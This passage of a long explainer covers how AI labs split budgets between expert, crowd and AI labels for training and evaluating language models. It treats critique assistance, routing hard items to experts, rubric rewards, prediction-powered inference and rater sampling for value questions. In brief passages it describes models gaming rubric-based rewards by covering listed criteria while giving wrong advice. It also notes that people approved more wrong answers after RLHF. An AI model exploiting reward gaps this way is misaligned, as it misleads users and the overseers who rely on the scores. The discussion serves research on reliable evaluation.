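The annotators were trained in the protocol but were not subject experts, and they cost about as much as crowd workers. The experiment therefore shows the value of careful checking with good tools, but not how much a lawyer or a doctor would add. On some specialized questions, the annotators could not easily tell which response was better, and the researchers considered AI models with search tools the only practical alternative to paying experts.

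The AI labelers were also mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be much better at filtering data without human help, as GPT-5.2's success against crowd workers suggests.

A lab can also use human-checked labels to identify which cheap labels to reverse, which it can't do with the cheap labels alone. Liu and colleagues took comparisons that their process had rejected, switched which response was marked as preferred, and added them to the training data. Their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They had no budget to check the reversed labels further, so some are probably wrong.

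A lab may not need millions of comparisons to benefit. About 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers suggest budgeting 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a label from AI models and 1 cent for an automatic check. In their example, a lab spends half of its $50,000 budget on 50,000 human labels. The example assumes the other $25,000 buys both 500,000 AI labels and 2.5 million automatic checks, but at these prices it would cover only one of the two.

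### AI assistance for raters

The protocol's large gain suggests that a lab can get much better labels from cheap raters by helping them check their answers. AI models can help by writing critiques. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. With a critique, a rater can check one suspicious sentence against the source, which takes less time and skill than searching the whole text for errors.

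Raters may start to trust the AI model too much. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on safety-related tasks. Raters corrected the AI model's errors less often with the kinds of assistance tested, even when their overall accuracy rose.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose an AI model is right on 90 items out of 100.

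| Who decides | Correct where the AI model is right (90 items) | Correct where it is wrong (10 items) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 70 | 6 | 76 |
| Rater who sees the AI model's answer | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| AI model alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Assistance raises the rater's accuracy by 12 points, but the lab would do slightly better with the AI model alone. With assistance, the rater also misses four of the six corrections that only the rater could have made. If a lab already has the AI model's labels, those corrections are the main reason to pay a person.

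In principle, a lab could combine judgments from people and AI models and keep the strengths of both. Shi and colleagues found that the two make different enough mistakes for this to be worthwhile. But on average, the methods they tried gave little improvement over the better source alone.

The benefit of assistance may also fade. In one set of experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved over time, and AI assistance then stopped helping them. A lab that tests an assistant only on new raters may overestimate how much it helps.

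### Sending the hard items to experts

If cheap labels are mostly right, experts who check all of them will spend most of their time confirming correct answers. Suppose an AI model labels 10,000 items and gets 1,000 wrong. To fix every error without guidance, experts would have to review all 10,000 items, but a perfect error detector would reduce that to the 1,000 wrong ones.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) use an AI model as the detector. One model labels all the items, a critic model estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the most suspicious ones. The researchers then trained small classifiers on the resulting labels. In their main tests, GPT-4o was both labeler and critic, and the datasets' own labels stood in for human review.

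| Task | Share of items reviewed | Accuracy, all human labels | Accuracy, AI labels only | Accuracy, AI labels with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 12% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Clothing | 22% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Car models | 10% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.5% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% |

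Reviewing between 10% and 34% of the items brought the classifiers to within 0.1 to 3.3 points of those trained entirely on human labels. In each case, the share reviewed equaled the AI model's error rate, so a perfect critic would have caught every mistake. A lab wouldn't know that rate in advance but could estimate it from a small random sample. The critic usually worked best when it was a different model from the labeler.

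Reviewing only suspicious items gives the lab a skewed sample of the data. The lab can instead choose items for review at random, with higher probabilities for suspicious ones, and weight each correction by 1 divided by the item's probability of review. An item with a 10% chance of review counts ten times, because it stands for about ten similar items. On average, the training loss is the same as it would be if people had labeled everything.

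That guarantee requires every item to have some chance of review, and very small chances lead to enormous weights. On the car photographs, one version of this method produced a classifier with 11.5% accuracy, while reviewing every item above a fixed level of suspicion gave 86.0%. Lin and colleagues recommend a fixed cutoff for its simplicity, but people then never check labels the critic rates below the cutoff.

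Disagreement between AI models is another sign that an item is hard. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this disagreement to improve a codebook, the written definitions and rules that raters follow. A few expert judgments can have a large effect this way, because a better codebook can improve every later label.

The task was to sort tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 29 kinds of teaching move, or none. Six AI models from different companies applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark as

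D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if they all give different answers.

Two education experts then each labeled 60 disputed remarks and explained their reasoning, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol used their explanations to rewrite the codebook. To compare this approach with others, the researchers had the six models label 4,032 different remarks on which the experts had already agreed.

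| Codebook | Models' accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% | |
| Rewritten by an AI model alone | 53.1% | none |
| AI revisions, edited by experts | 52.0% to 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to an AI model's questions | 55.2% to 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours on the whole project |

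Experts who edited the AI model's draft improved it very little. Labeling disputed cases worked much better, perhaps because it made the experts decide which side of each boundary was right. At $110 an hour, the 5.6 hours of labeling would cost about $620.

The comparison with the six-month codebook is not entirely fair. The 300 hours also produced the test labels and taught the experts the task before the shorter experiment began. In that experiment, the experts did the labeling exercise last, after two other exercises on the same codebook. Experts new to the material would probably need more than three hours.

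A hard item isn't always worth an expert's time, because its label may make little difference to the trained model. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Lester James Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chose the mixture with the best prediction. Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, benefited most from human labels.

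*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a related system for online shopping data. The system predicts whether an AI model can label an item directly or needs to reason first, and sends the item to a person if neither approach looks reliable.

Selecting items this way doesn't always help. When Mallen and Belrose bought expert labels for the items their model was least certain about, accuracy improved at only one of the budgets they tried.

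### When all the cheap raters agree

Routing depends on some sign that a label may be wrong. If all the cheap raters confidently give the same wrong answer, there may be no such sign, so the item may never reach an expert.

AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

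Even so, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten of those cases at least one model gave the correct answer. A lab that sent a lawyer every question on which the models disagreed would catch most of the majority's errors, but it might have to pay for a lot of reviews. With only two or three models, it would catch far fewer errors.

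Using a different type of rater may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and specialized decision models apply scoring criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length, so passing uncertain items from one type to the other brought only small gains.

The tutoring study had a similar problem. On the ten labels where the models disagreed least, their F1 score was only 0.66 with the initial codebook and 0.73 with the best one. More than half of the test remarks had these labels, so the models still made many mistakes where they tended to agree.

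One solution is to spend part of the expert budget on randomly chosen items, including those on which the cheap raters agree. Suppose they agree on 8,000 of 10,000 items and are wrong on 5% of those, or 400. A random sample of 100 of the 8,000 would contain only about five of these errors, and expert review would cost $7,050 at $70.50 per item. But if three of the five errors concern the same point of law, the lab can search for similar items and have experts review those next.

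Random checks are less useful for rare mistakes. If an error affects 1% of items, a sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time.

A lab can also direct experts to subjects that its data barely covers, whether or not the cheap raters disagree about them. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Thomson* to collect expert data for a model aimed at law, tax and journalism. Their overview doesn't separate the effect of this approach from the effects of their many other changes.

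### Having experts write the criteria

Instead of judging responses, experts can write a rubric and leave the judging to a cheaper rater. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s_k is the response's score on criterion k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. Suppose a lawyer gives 5 points for naming the right statute, 3 for stating the filing deadline and −8 for citing a case that doesn't exist. A response that names the right statute, omits the deadline and invents a case gets 5 − 8 = −3 points.

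The rater should need as little knowledge as possible. The instructions for writing rubrics in *QUBRIC* (2026) require each criterion to contain all the details needed to apply it. For example, a rater who doesn't know the law can apply "states that the deadline is 180 days" but not "states the correct deadline."

The $1,100 rubric from the earlier example costs about as much as 16 of the lawyer's reviews. If an AI model can use it to grade responses for almost nothing, the rubric is cheaper once the lab needs to grade more than 16 responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning easily exceeds that number. In an *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, a small language model wrote eight responses to each prompt on each of five passes through the data, so each rubric was used to grade 40 responses.

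That experiment used 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, and the AI grader cost only about $12. The model's average score on prompts outside the training set rose from 0.756 to 0.795. These scores probably overstate the gain, because the researchers also used those outside prompts to choose the best of ten versions of the model. The average score on the training prompts began to fall after the third pass.

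Medicine offers the easiest check of whether cheap graders can apply experts' criteria correctly. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria for 5,000 conversations. OpenAI then compared an AI grader's judgments with physicians' judgments, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of the data and reported a score of 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), an open model with 31 billion parameters scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians.

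A cheap grader can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, though that agreement is far from perfect. The check covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so it doesn't show how well the grader applies the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

The choice of grader also affects scores. When *MeditronFO* regraded one model with a different grader, the model's score on the general criteria was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's, but its score on the full benchmark was higher. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a physician-aligned grader did for all 11 models tested. A grader that is equally strict about everything may still rank responses correctly. Uneven strictness is more harmful in training, because the model can raise its score by concentrating on criteria the grader marks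 as met too easily.

Smaller graders often struggle to follow complicated rubrics, so *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grader to match the median score from several stronger models. The median is still wrong when most of those models make the same mistake.

An AI model can also write the rubrics, but according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rubrics tend to emphasize general qualities such as clarity and relevance and to neglect the specialized knowledge a task requires, which is where an expert would be most useful. *RUBAS* (2026) compares AI-written rubrics for agent safety with a version that people had revised. The scoring patterns were broadly similar, but the revised rubric was generally stricter, probably because people had tightened vague or overly permissive criteria.

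Having experts revise a rubric drafted by an AI model would cost less than having them write one from scratch. But in the tutoring study, experts who edited a model's draft hardly improved it. Experts might help more if they were shown some responses that score highly on the draft rubric and asked what is wrong with those responses.

Even an excellent rubric is incomplete, and training can exploit the gaps. A model may learn to mention everything in the rubric while giving advice that is confusing or wrong in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by merging 20 to 30 criteria into two to five broader ones, and it tests the resulting medical models against physicians' criteria that were not used in training. A lab can run a similar test by asking its experts for a few extra criteria and keeping them out of the reward. If the model's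 score keeps rising on the criteria it trains on but falls on the extra ones, training has gone too far.

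## Does the answer change when labels measure a model instead of training it?

Yes, the answer changes. Training needs labels that are mostly correct on every kind of item, because a model learns the mistakes its raters share. Measuring a model usually requires only a correct average. A small expert sample can show how far off the average of many cheap labels is, even if nobody knows which of those labels are wrong, so for measurement it is often best to buy both kinds.

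Suppose a lab has $10,000 to find out what share of a model's legal answers are correct. Cheap labels cost 50 cents and expert labels cost $50. If the lab buys 20,000 cheap labels and the raters accept 58% of the answers, the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of only 0.35 percentage points. But if lawyers would accept only 52%, the estimate is six points too high, and buying more cheap labels would make the lab more confident without correcting the error. An estimate from 200 expert labels would be right on average, but its standard error would be 3.5 points.

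### Correcting a cheap average

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the two kinds of label:

- Cheap raters label a large random sample of answers, and the lab averages their labels.
- Experts and cheap raters both label a smaller random sample. The lab subtracts the cheap label from the expert label on each answer and averages the differences.
- The lab adds the two averages.

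In the example, the cheap labels average 58%, and adding the average difference of about −6 points gives an estimate of about 52%. The cheap raters' bias cancels out because it raises their average and lowers the average difference by the same amount.

The experts must judge a random sample of the answers that the cheap raters judge. The result estimates what experts would decide, so any mistake that the experts share remains in it. The lab also has to measure the difference again for each new model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before, so a correction measured on the original model would have made the trained one look too good.

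### Dividing the money

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, has one part for each sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give it as

variance = σ_g² / n_w + σ_r² / n_e

Here σ_g is the standard deviation of the cheap labels, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the differences between expert and cheap labels. If the two kinds of rater usually agree, most differences are zero, σ_r is small, and a few expert labels are enough.

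Another dollar spent on cheap labels reduces the variance by about σ_g² / (c_w n_w²), and another dollar spent on experts reduces it by about σ_r² / (c_e n_e²). At the best split these are equal, which gives

n_e / n_w = (σ_r / σ_g) × √(c_w / c_e)

For yes-or-no labels split about evenly between the two answers, σ_g is about 0.5. Suppose the cheap raters disagree with the experts on about 9% of answers, which makes σ_r about 0.3. Then n_e / n_w = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and $10,000 buys about 171 expert labels and 2,857 cheap ones. (This ignores the $86 for cheap labels on the experts' items.) The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 expert labels alone. Reaching 2.5 points with experts alone would take about 408 labels and cost $20,400.

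Experts still receive 86% of the money because their labels cost so much more. Lowering the price of cheap labels from 50 cents to half a cent would reduce the standard error only to 2.2 points, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction.

The next table repeats the calculation for cheap raters of different quality, assuming they wrongly accept answers as often as they wrongly reject them.

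| Cheap raters disagree with experts | Expert labels | Cheap labels | Standard error | Expert labels needed without cheap ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 148 | 5,224 | 1.4 points | 1,365 |
| 9% | 171 | 2,857 | 2.5 points | 408 |
| 20% | 180 | 2,011 | 3.5 points | 202 |
| 30% | 183 | 1,673 | 4.2 points | 140 |

At 20% disagreement, the cheap labels are barely worth buying, and at 30% the lab would do better to spend all $10,000 on 200 expert labels.

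*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best split for a slightly more efficient version, in which the cheap labels on the experts' items also count toward the cheap average. With 9% disagreement, the lab would buy cheap labels for about 2,353 answers and send 176 of those to experts, for a standard error of 2.4 points. The paper also proves that, in this version, the lab should ignore the cheap labels when the average squared difference between the two kinds of label is at least c_e / (c_e + c_w) of the expert labels' variance. At these prices, the threshold is about 25% disagreement.

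### How much can cheap labels save?

A lab can get some benefit even from a poor rater by multiplying the cheap labels by a weight, λ, in both averages. A weight of zero ignores the cheap labels, so with the best weight the estimate is never less precise than one from the same expert labels alone. However, the lab has to estimate that weight from its data.

If cheap labels are almost free, the share of expert labels they save is about the square of their correlation with the expert labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this result to choose among automatic scores for machine translation. If the squared correlation is 0.4, a lab needs about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. Even a score that tends to be low when people's ratings are high can help, because it can be given a negative weight.

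For balanced yes-or-no labels with random errors at rate η, the squared correlation is (1 − 2η)², the same as the exchange rate for training. At η = 0.3, a lab can keep replacing each correct training label with seven cheap ones, but in measurement even an unlimited number of cheap labels would save only 16% of the expert labels. The method doesn't assume that the errors are random, so the lab still needs experts to measure the cheap labels' bias.

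The savings are smallest for the newest models. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge scores answers correctly no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, cheap labels can at most double the value of each expert label. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge correctly assesses 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge will reject 9 of the 10 wrong ones and also 9 of the 90 right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores is 0.39, so each expert label is worth at most 1.64 expert labels used without the judge.

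In the legal example, this limit did not apply because the cheap raters were right about 91% of the time and the model only 52%. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each expert label worth up to four. Judges are most likely to have this advantage when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

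Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no judgments on exam questions and found that the best possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. The best possible gain stayed below two when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but not enough to push the gain above two for models stronger than the judge.

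### Several cheap raters, and choosing what experts see

A lab can often choose among several cheap raters, such as a small AI model and a larger, more expensive one. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how many items each combination of raters should label. In one possible plan, the small model labels the most items, the larger model corrects the small model's average, and experts correct the larger model's average on the smallest sample. In their experiments, the best plan relied mainly on the cheapest AI raters when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew.

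The lab can also send experts more of the items that the cheap rater is likely to get wrong, if it weights the corrections as in the training method described earlier. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that an item's probability of expert review should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, except that the most uncertain items should always go to the expert. An item with a 25% chance of a wrong cheap label should therefore be five times as likely to go to an expert as one with a 1% chance.

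The benefit depends on how unevenly the errors are distributed. Suppose cheap raters are wrong 1% of the time on four fifths of the items and 41% of the time on the rest, or 9% overall. Choosing items this way would take about half as many expert labels as random selection to correct the average equally well.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the idea by estimating how often GPT-4 answered people's chatbot questions better than Claude 2.1, two models from 2023. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach an error of five points. But the expensive rater was an AI model, so the result doesn't show how much a lab would save on human experts. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, cheap labels helped, but choosing the items added little.

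Two studies from 2026 measured savings with human labels:

- Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, compared the odds of an enlarged heart in patients over and under 40, using chest X-rays. An AI model's errors may differ between the two age groups, which would distort the comparison even if its overall accuracy were high. Their method learns from data how an item's uncertainty should affect its chance of review.
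- Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, worked with a nonprofit that helps homeless people and has about 40,000 case notes. Experts found that 4.6% of notes from 2019 recorded a milestone toward housing, but an AI model, Gemma 3 12B, found only about 1%. Chae and colleagues chose which notes experts should read to estimate the effect of more frequent outreach, then tested the method on users' votes about chatbot answers.

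| Study | What it estimated | Alternative | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Candès | Difference in heart enlargement by age | Random human labels, no AI predictions | Up to nearly two thirds of human labels |
| Chae and colleagues | Housing placement | Random choice of notes | 26% to 31% of expert labels |
| Chae and colleagues | Progress toward a housing application | Random choice of notes | 25% to 28% of expert labels |
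| Chae and colleagues | Quality of chatbot answers | Random choice of votes | 37% to 48% of human labels |

The first saving looks larger partly because it includes the benefit of using AI predictions at all, while the others come only from changing how items are chosen.

In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine both extensions by choosing, for each item, which cheap raters to use and the probability of expert review. They found that the gains varied with prices, error patterns and budgets.

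Before using these methods, the lab must also pay to learn where the cheap raters make mistakes. Brawand and colleagues used a separate set of fully labeled items for this and left its cost out of the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 expensive labels when they had no related dataset. At $50 each, those labels would use up the whole $10,000 in the legal example, although the lab could include them in its final estimate. The methods are therefore most useful to a lab that tests many similar models and can use what it learned from earlier ones to decide which items experts should see.

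### Finding the better of two models

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that a lab that only needs to know which of two models is better should, if its budget is large enough, collect one label on each of many items instead of taking a majority vote on fewer. This matches the earlier result for training data.

The theorem covers classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. If one classifier is more accurate than another by ε and each label is right with probability q, its expected lead on the test is (2q − 1)ε. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies this lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labeling three times as many items once each instead divides the random error by √3, about 1.73, so it helps more. This is only the intuition, and the full proof uses a theorem about the probability of rare outcomes.

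Suppose one model is right 85% of the time and another 80%, their errors are independent, and the lab has 3,000 labels that are each right 70% of the time. By a normal approximation, the better model wins with these probabilities:

| Labels per item | Items | Better model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 98% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 5 | 600 | 93% |

The proof applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including very small tests, and found no meaningful exception. The result depends on several assumptions:

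- Labels are right more often than not on every item.
- Labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right.
- Differences in difficulty between items don't weaken majority votes much more on the items that only the worse model gets right.
- Extra unlabeled items cost almost nothing.

The second assumption fails if the worse model shares the raters' mistakes, perhaps because it learned from their labels. Suppose the better model alone is right on 15% of items and the worse model alone is right on 5%. If raters are right 60% of the time on the 15% and 90% of the time on the 5%, the better model's expected lead is 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 point. The worse model will appear ahead, and a larger test with one label per item will only make the wrong result more certain. Five votes per item would give the better model a lead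 of about 0.6 points, and eleven votes a lead of 2.6 points.

Majority votes can't help if most raters are wrong on the items that only the better model gets right. An AI judge that is weaker than both models can cause an extreme version of this problem. Suppose both models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge does. Whenever the models disagree, the judge must give the same answer as the model that is wrong, so the better model always gets the lower score.

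High overall agreement doesn't rule this out. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge who agrees with the true scores 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without a correction, a lab could be sure which model was better only if the two differed by more than 30 points.

Expert labels can correct a comparison between two systems the same way they correct an average. Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply prediction-powered inference to the difference between the systems' scores on the same inputs. On translation data, this generally took fewer human labels than testing each system on different inputs.

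Dorner and Hardt's advice applies to ranking models, not to measuring exactly how accurate each one is. They also suggest collecting several labels for each item in a small set before building a test, to find unclear instructions and check that raters are right more often than not.

### More items or more raters?

When raters disagree because they hold different opinions, a lab may want to measure the disagreement as well as the majority view. If 55% of people find one comment toxic and 95% find another toxic, both comments get the same majority label, but a good model should treat them differently.

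In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator based on real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They used it to compare two models on tests with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item, and recorded which tests could reliably detect the difference between the models.

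The best division depended on the measure. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty, explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that more items help most if the lab wants to know how often a model matches the majority, as Dorner and Hardt's theorem would suggest. If the lab wants to compare a model's predictions with the full range of opinions, it needs more raters per item.

Suppose 60% of people find each comment toxic, and a model correctly predicts 60% every time. With five raters per comment, the observed share will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average, so a perfect model will appear to be wrong by that amount. Adding comments doesn't reduce this error, because the lab averages the size of each difference, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel. The error falls to about 9 points with 20 raters per comment, and to about 4 with 100.

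For every dataset, Pandita and colleagues found at least one measure for which 1,000 labels or fewer were enough. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item, whereas Korn and Welty say most researchers use one to five. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that when the total number of labels is fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item.

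A lab may need more labels than these simulations suggest if the same people rate many items. An unusually strict rater will be strict throughout, so that person's labels are not independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that reliable comparisons need a larger budget once raters' behavior across items is taken into account. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot safety conversations and from 9 to 20 on toxic comments.

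## Who should label when the question is one of values?

The choice of labeler depends on what the label is supposed to record. Experts are the best judges of whether a response is true, users are the best judges of what they themselves want, and only a sample of the public can show what the public finds acceptable. For this last question, the lab wants to measure the untrained raters' own opinions, so they are not a cheap substitute for experts.

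One label can mix all three questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project on contested prompts, observes that people who rate answers in value-sensitive settings rarely judge correctness alone. They also weigh, for example, caution against helpfulness or empathy against directness. Even a question about a date can involve such a choice. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A rater who prefers one date may know both facts and consider one event more important. A reward model trained on the majority's choice would learn to score the other answer lower.

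### Disagreement as information, and as error

If a question has no correct answer, the error rate η has no meaning, and disagreement between raters may be what the lab needs to know, though some of that disagreement is still noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some labels record a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some no preference at all. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three raters per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one rater has a different threshold for offense or misread the post.

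Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show that participants' disagreements followed cultural or regional lines, though the study does show that a forced choice hides how many answers people would accept.

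A lab can learn more about why raters disagree by asking some of them the same question again a few weeks later. If the raters repeat their earlier answers, they probably hold different views. If their answers change, the question may be unclear or they may not care much about it.

### More people or more labels from each?

Suppose a lab wants to know what share of a model's responses the public would find acceptable. It picks m people at random and asks each to judge k randomly chosen responses. The variance of its estimate is

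σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (mk)

Here σ_b² is the variance between people, some of whom are stricter than others, and σ_w² is the variance within one person's labels. Suppose people accept 60% of responses on average, and that this rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Then σ_b² is 0.2² = 0.04. A yes-or-no label with a 60% average has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves 0.2 for σ_w². The table shows four ways to collect 2,000 labels.

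| People | Labels from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

If the 20 people were specialists who each gave unlimited labels, the standard error would still be 4.5 points. Even that assumes their opinions vary as much as the public's and have the same average.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reward models. It gives an upper bound on the gap between a model's measured error and its error across all users. The bound contains the same two kinds of variance, and more labels per rater reduce only one of them. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different randomly chosen person.

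That may not be practical, because recruiting people costs money. If recruiting one person costs as much as r labels, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

k = √(r × σ_w² / σ_b²)

With the values above and r = 10, each person should give about seven labels. The lab should also spread its raters across all the items, because *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* finds that giving separate batches to separate groups of raters adds variance.

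### A large sample of the wrong people

Adding raters doesn't correct a biased sample, just as adding cheap labels doesn't correct a biased average. If the acceptance rate on a lab's online panel is 8 percentage points higher than the public's, 20 people chosen at random from the public will usually give a better estimate than 1,000 panel members. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and warns that a narrow choice of raters can amplify bias in the resulting models.

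In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone else. They collected ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, then simulated small groups picking their favorite model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick one that the wider population rated lower. Groups drawn only from men, white people or people aged 45 and over tended to pick models that served others less well. In one US comparison, 100 white participants made a better choice for the population as a whole than 100 representative participants did, but a worse choice for non-white participants, which the population average alone would not show.

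More recent studies also find differences between groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts related to gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them 41% less helpful than younger people did. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on either rating but did affect how emotionally aware people found the responses. Agreement on toxicity was also low within the groups tested (alpha of 0.33 to 0.44), so a lab can't assume that one woman or one conservative will rate responses the way the rest of their group would.

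The wording of the question matters too. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge AI-generated images. When people rated how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. When they estimated how harmful others would find it, the probability was 0.53. A lab that wants people's own views should therefore ask for them.

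Even a representative panel can't choose an answer it never sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. This change costs almost nothing and may improve a preference dataset more than recruiting additional raters would.

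### What the average leaves out

A precise estimate of the average view can be a poor guide to what individuals want. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another. A model that always gives the first answer disappoints nearly half its users, while a model adapted to each user could satisfy them all. The researchers propose a reward model that learns general features of responses from many raters, then uses a few labels from a new user to estimate how much that user values each one.

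*CoVal* shows the same gap between a crowd and its members. About 1,000 people from 19 countries wrote and rated criteria for good answers. Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to score new responses. For pairs of responses, the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, but matched an individual's choice only slightly more than 60% of the time.

Conflicting preferences can also make a reward model worse. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on a fixed number of comparisons while increasing the pool of raters from 10 to 100. Three conventional reward models got worse as the pool grew, and the initially strongest one declined most. A model with four components, each able to learn different criteria, was almost unaffected. It performed about as well as the best conventional model with 10 raters, but with 100 it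 scored 84.3 on movement tasks, compared with 77.4 for the best conventional model.

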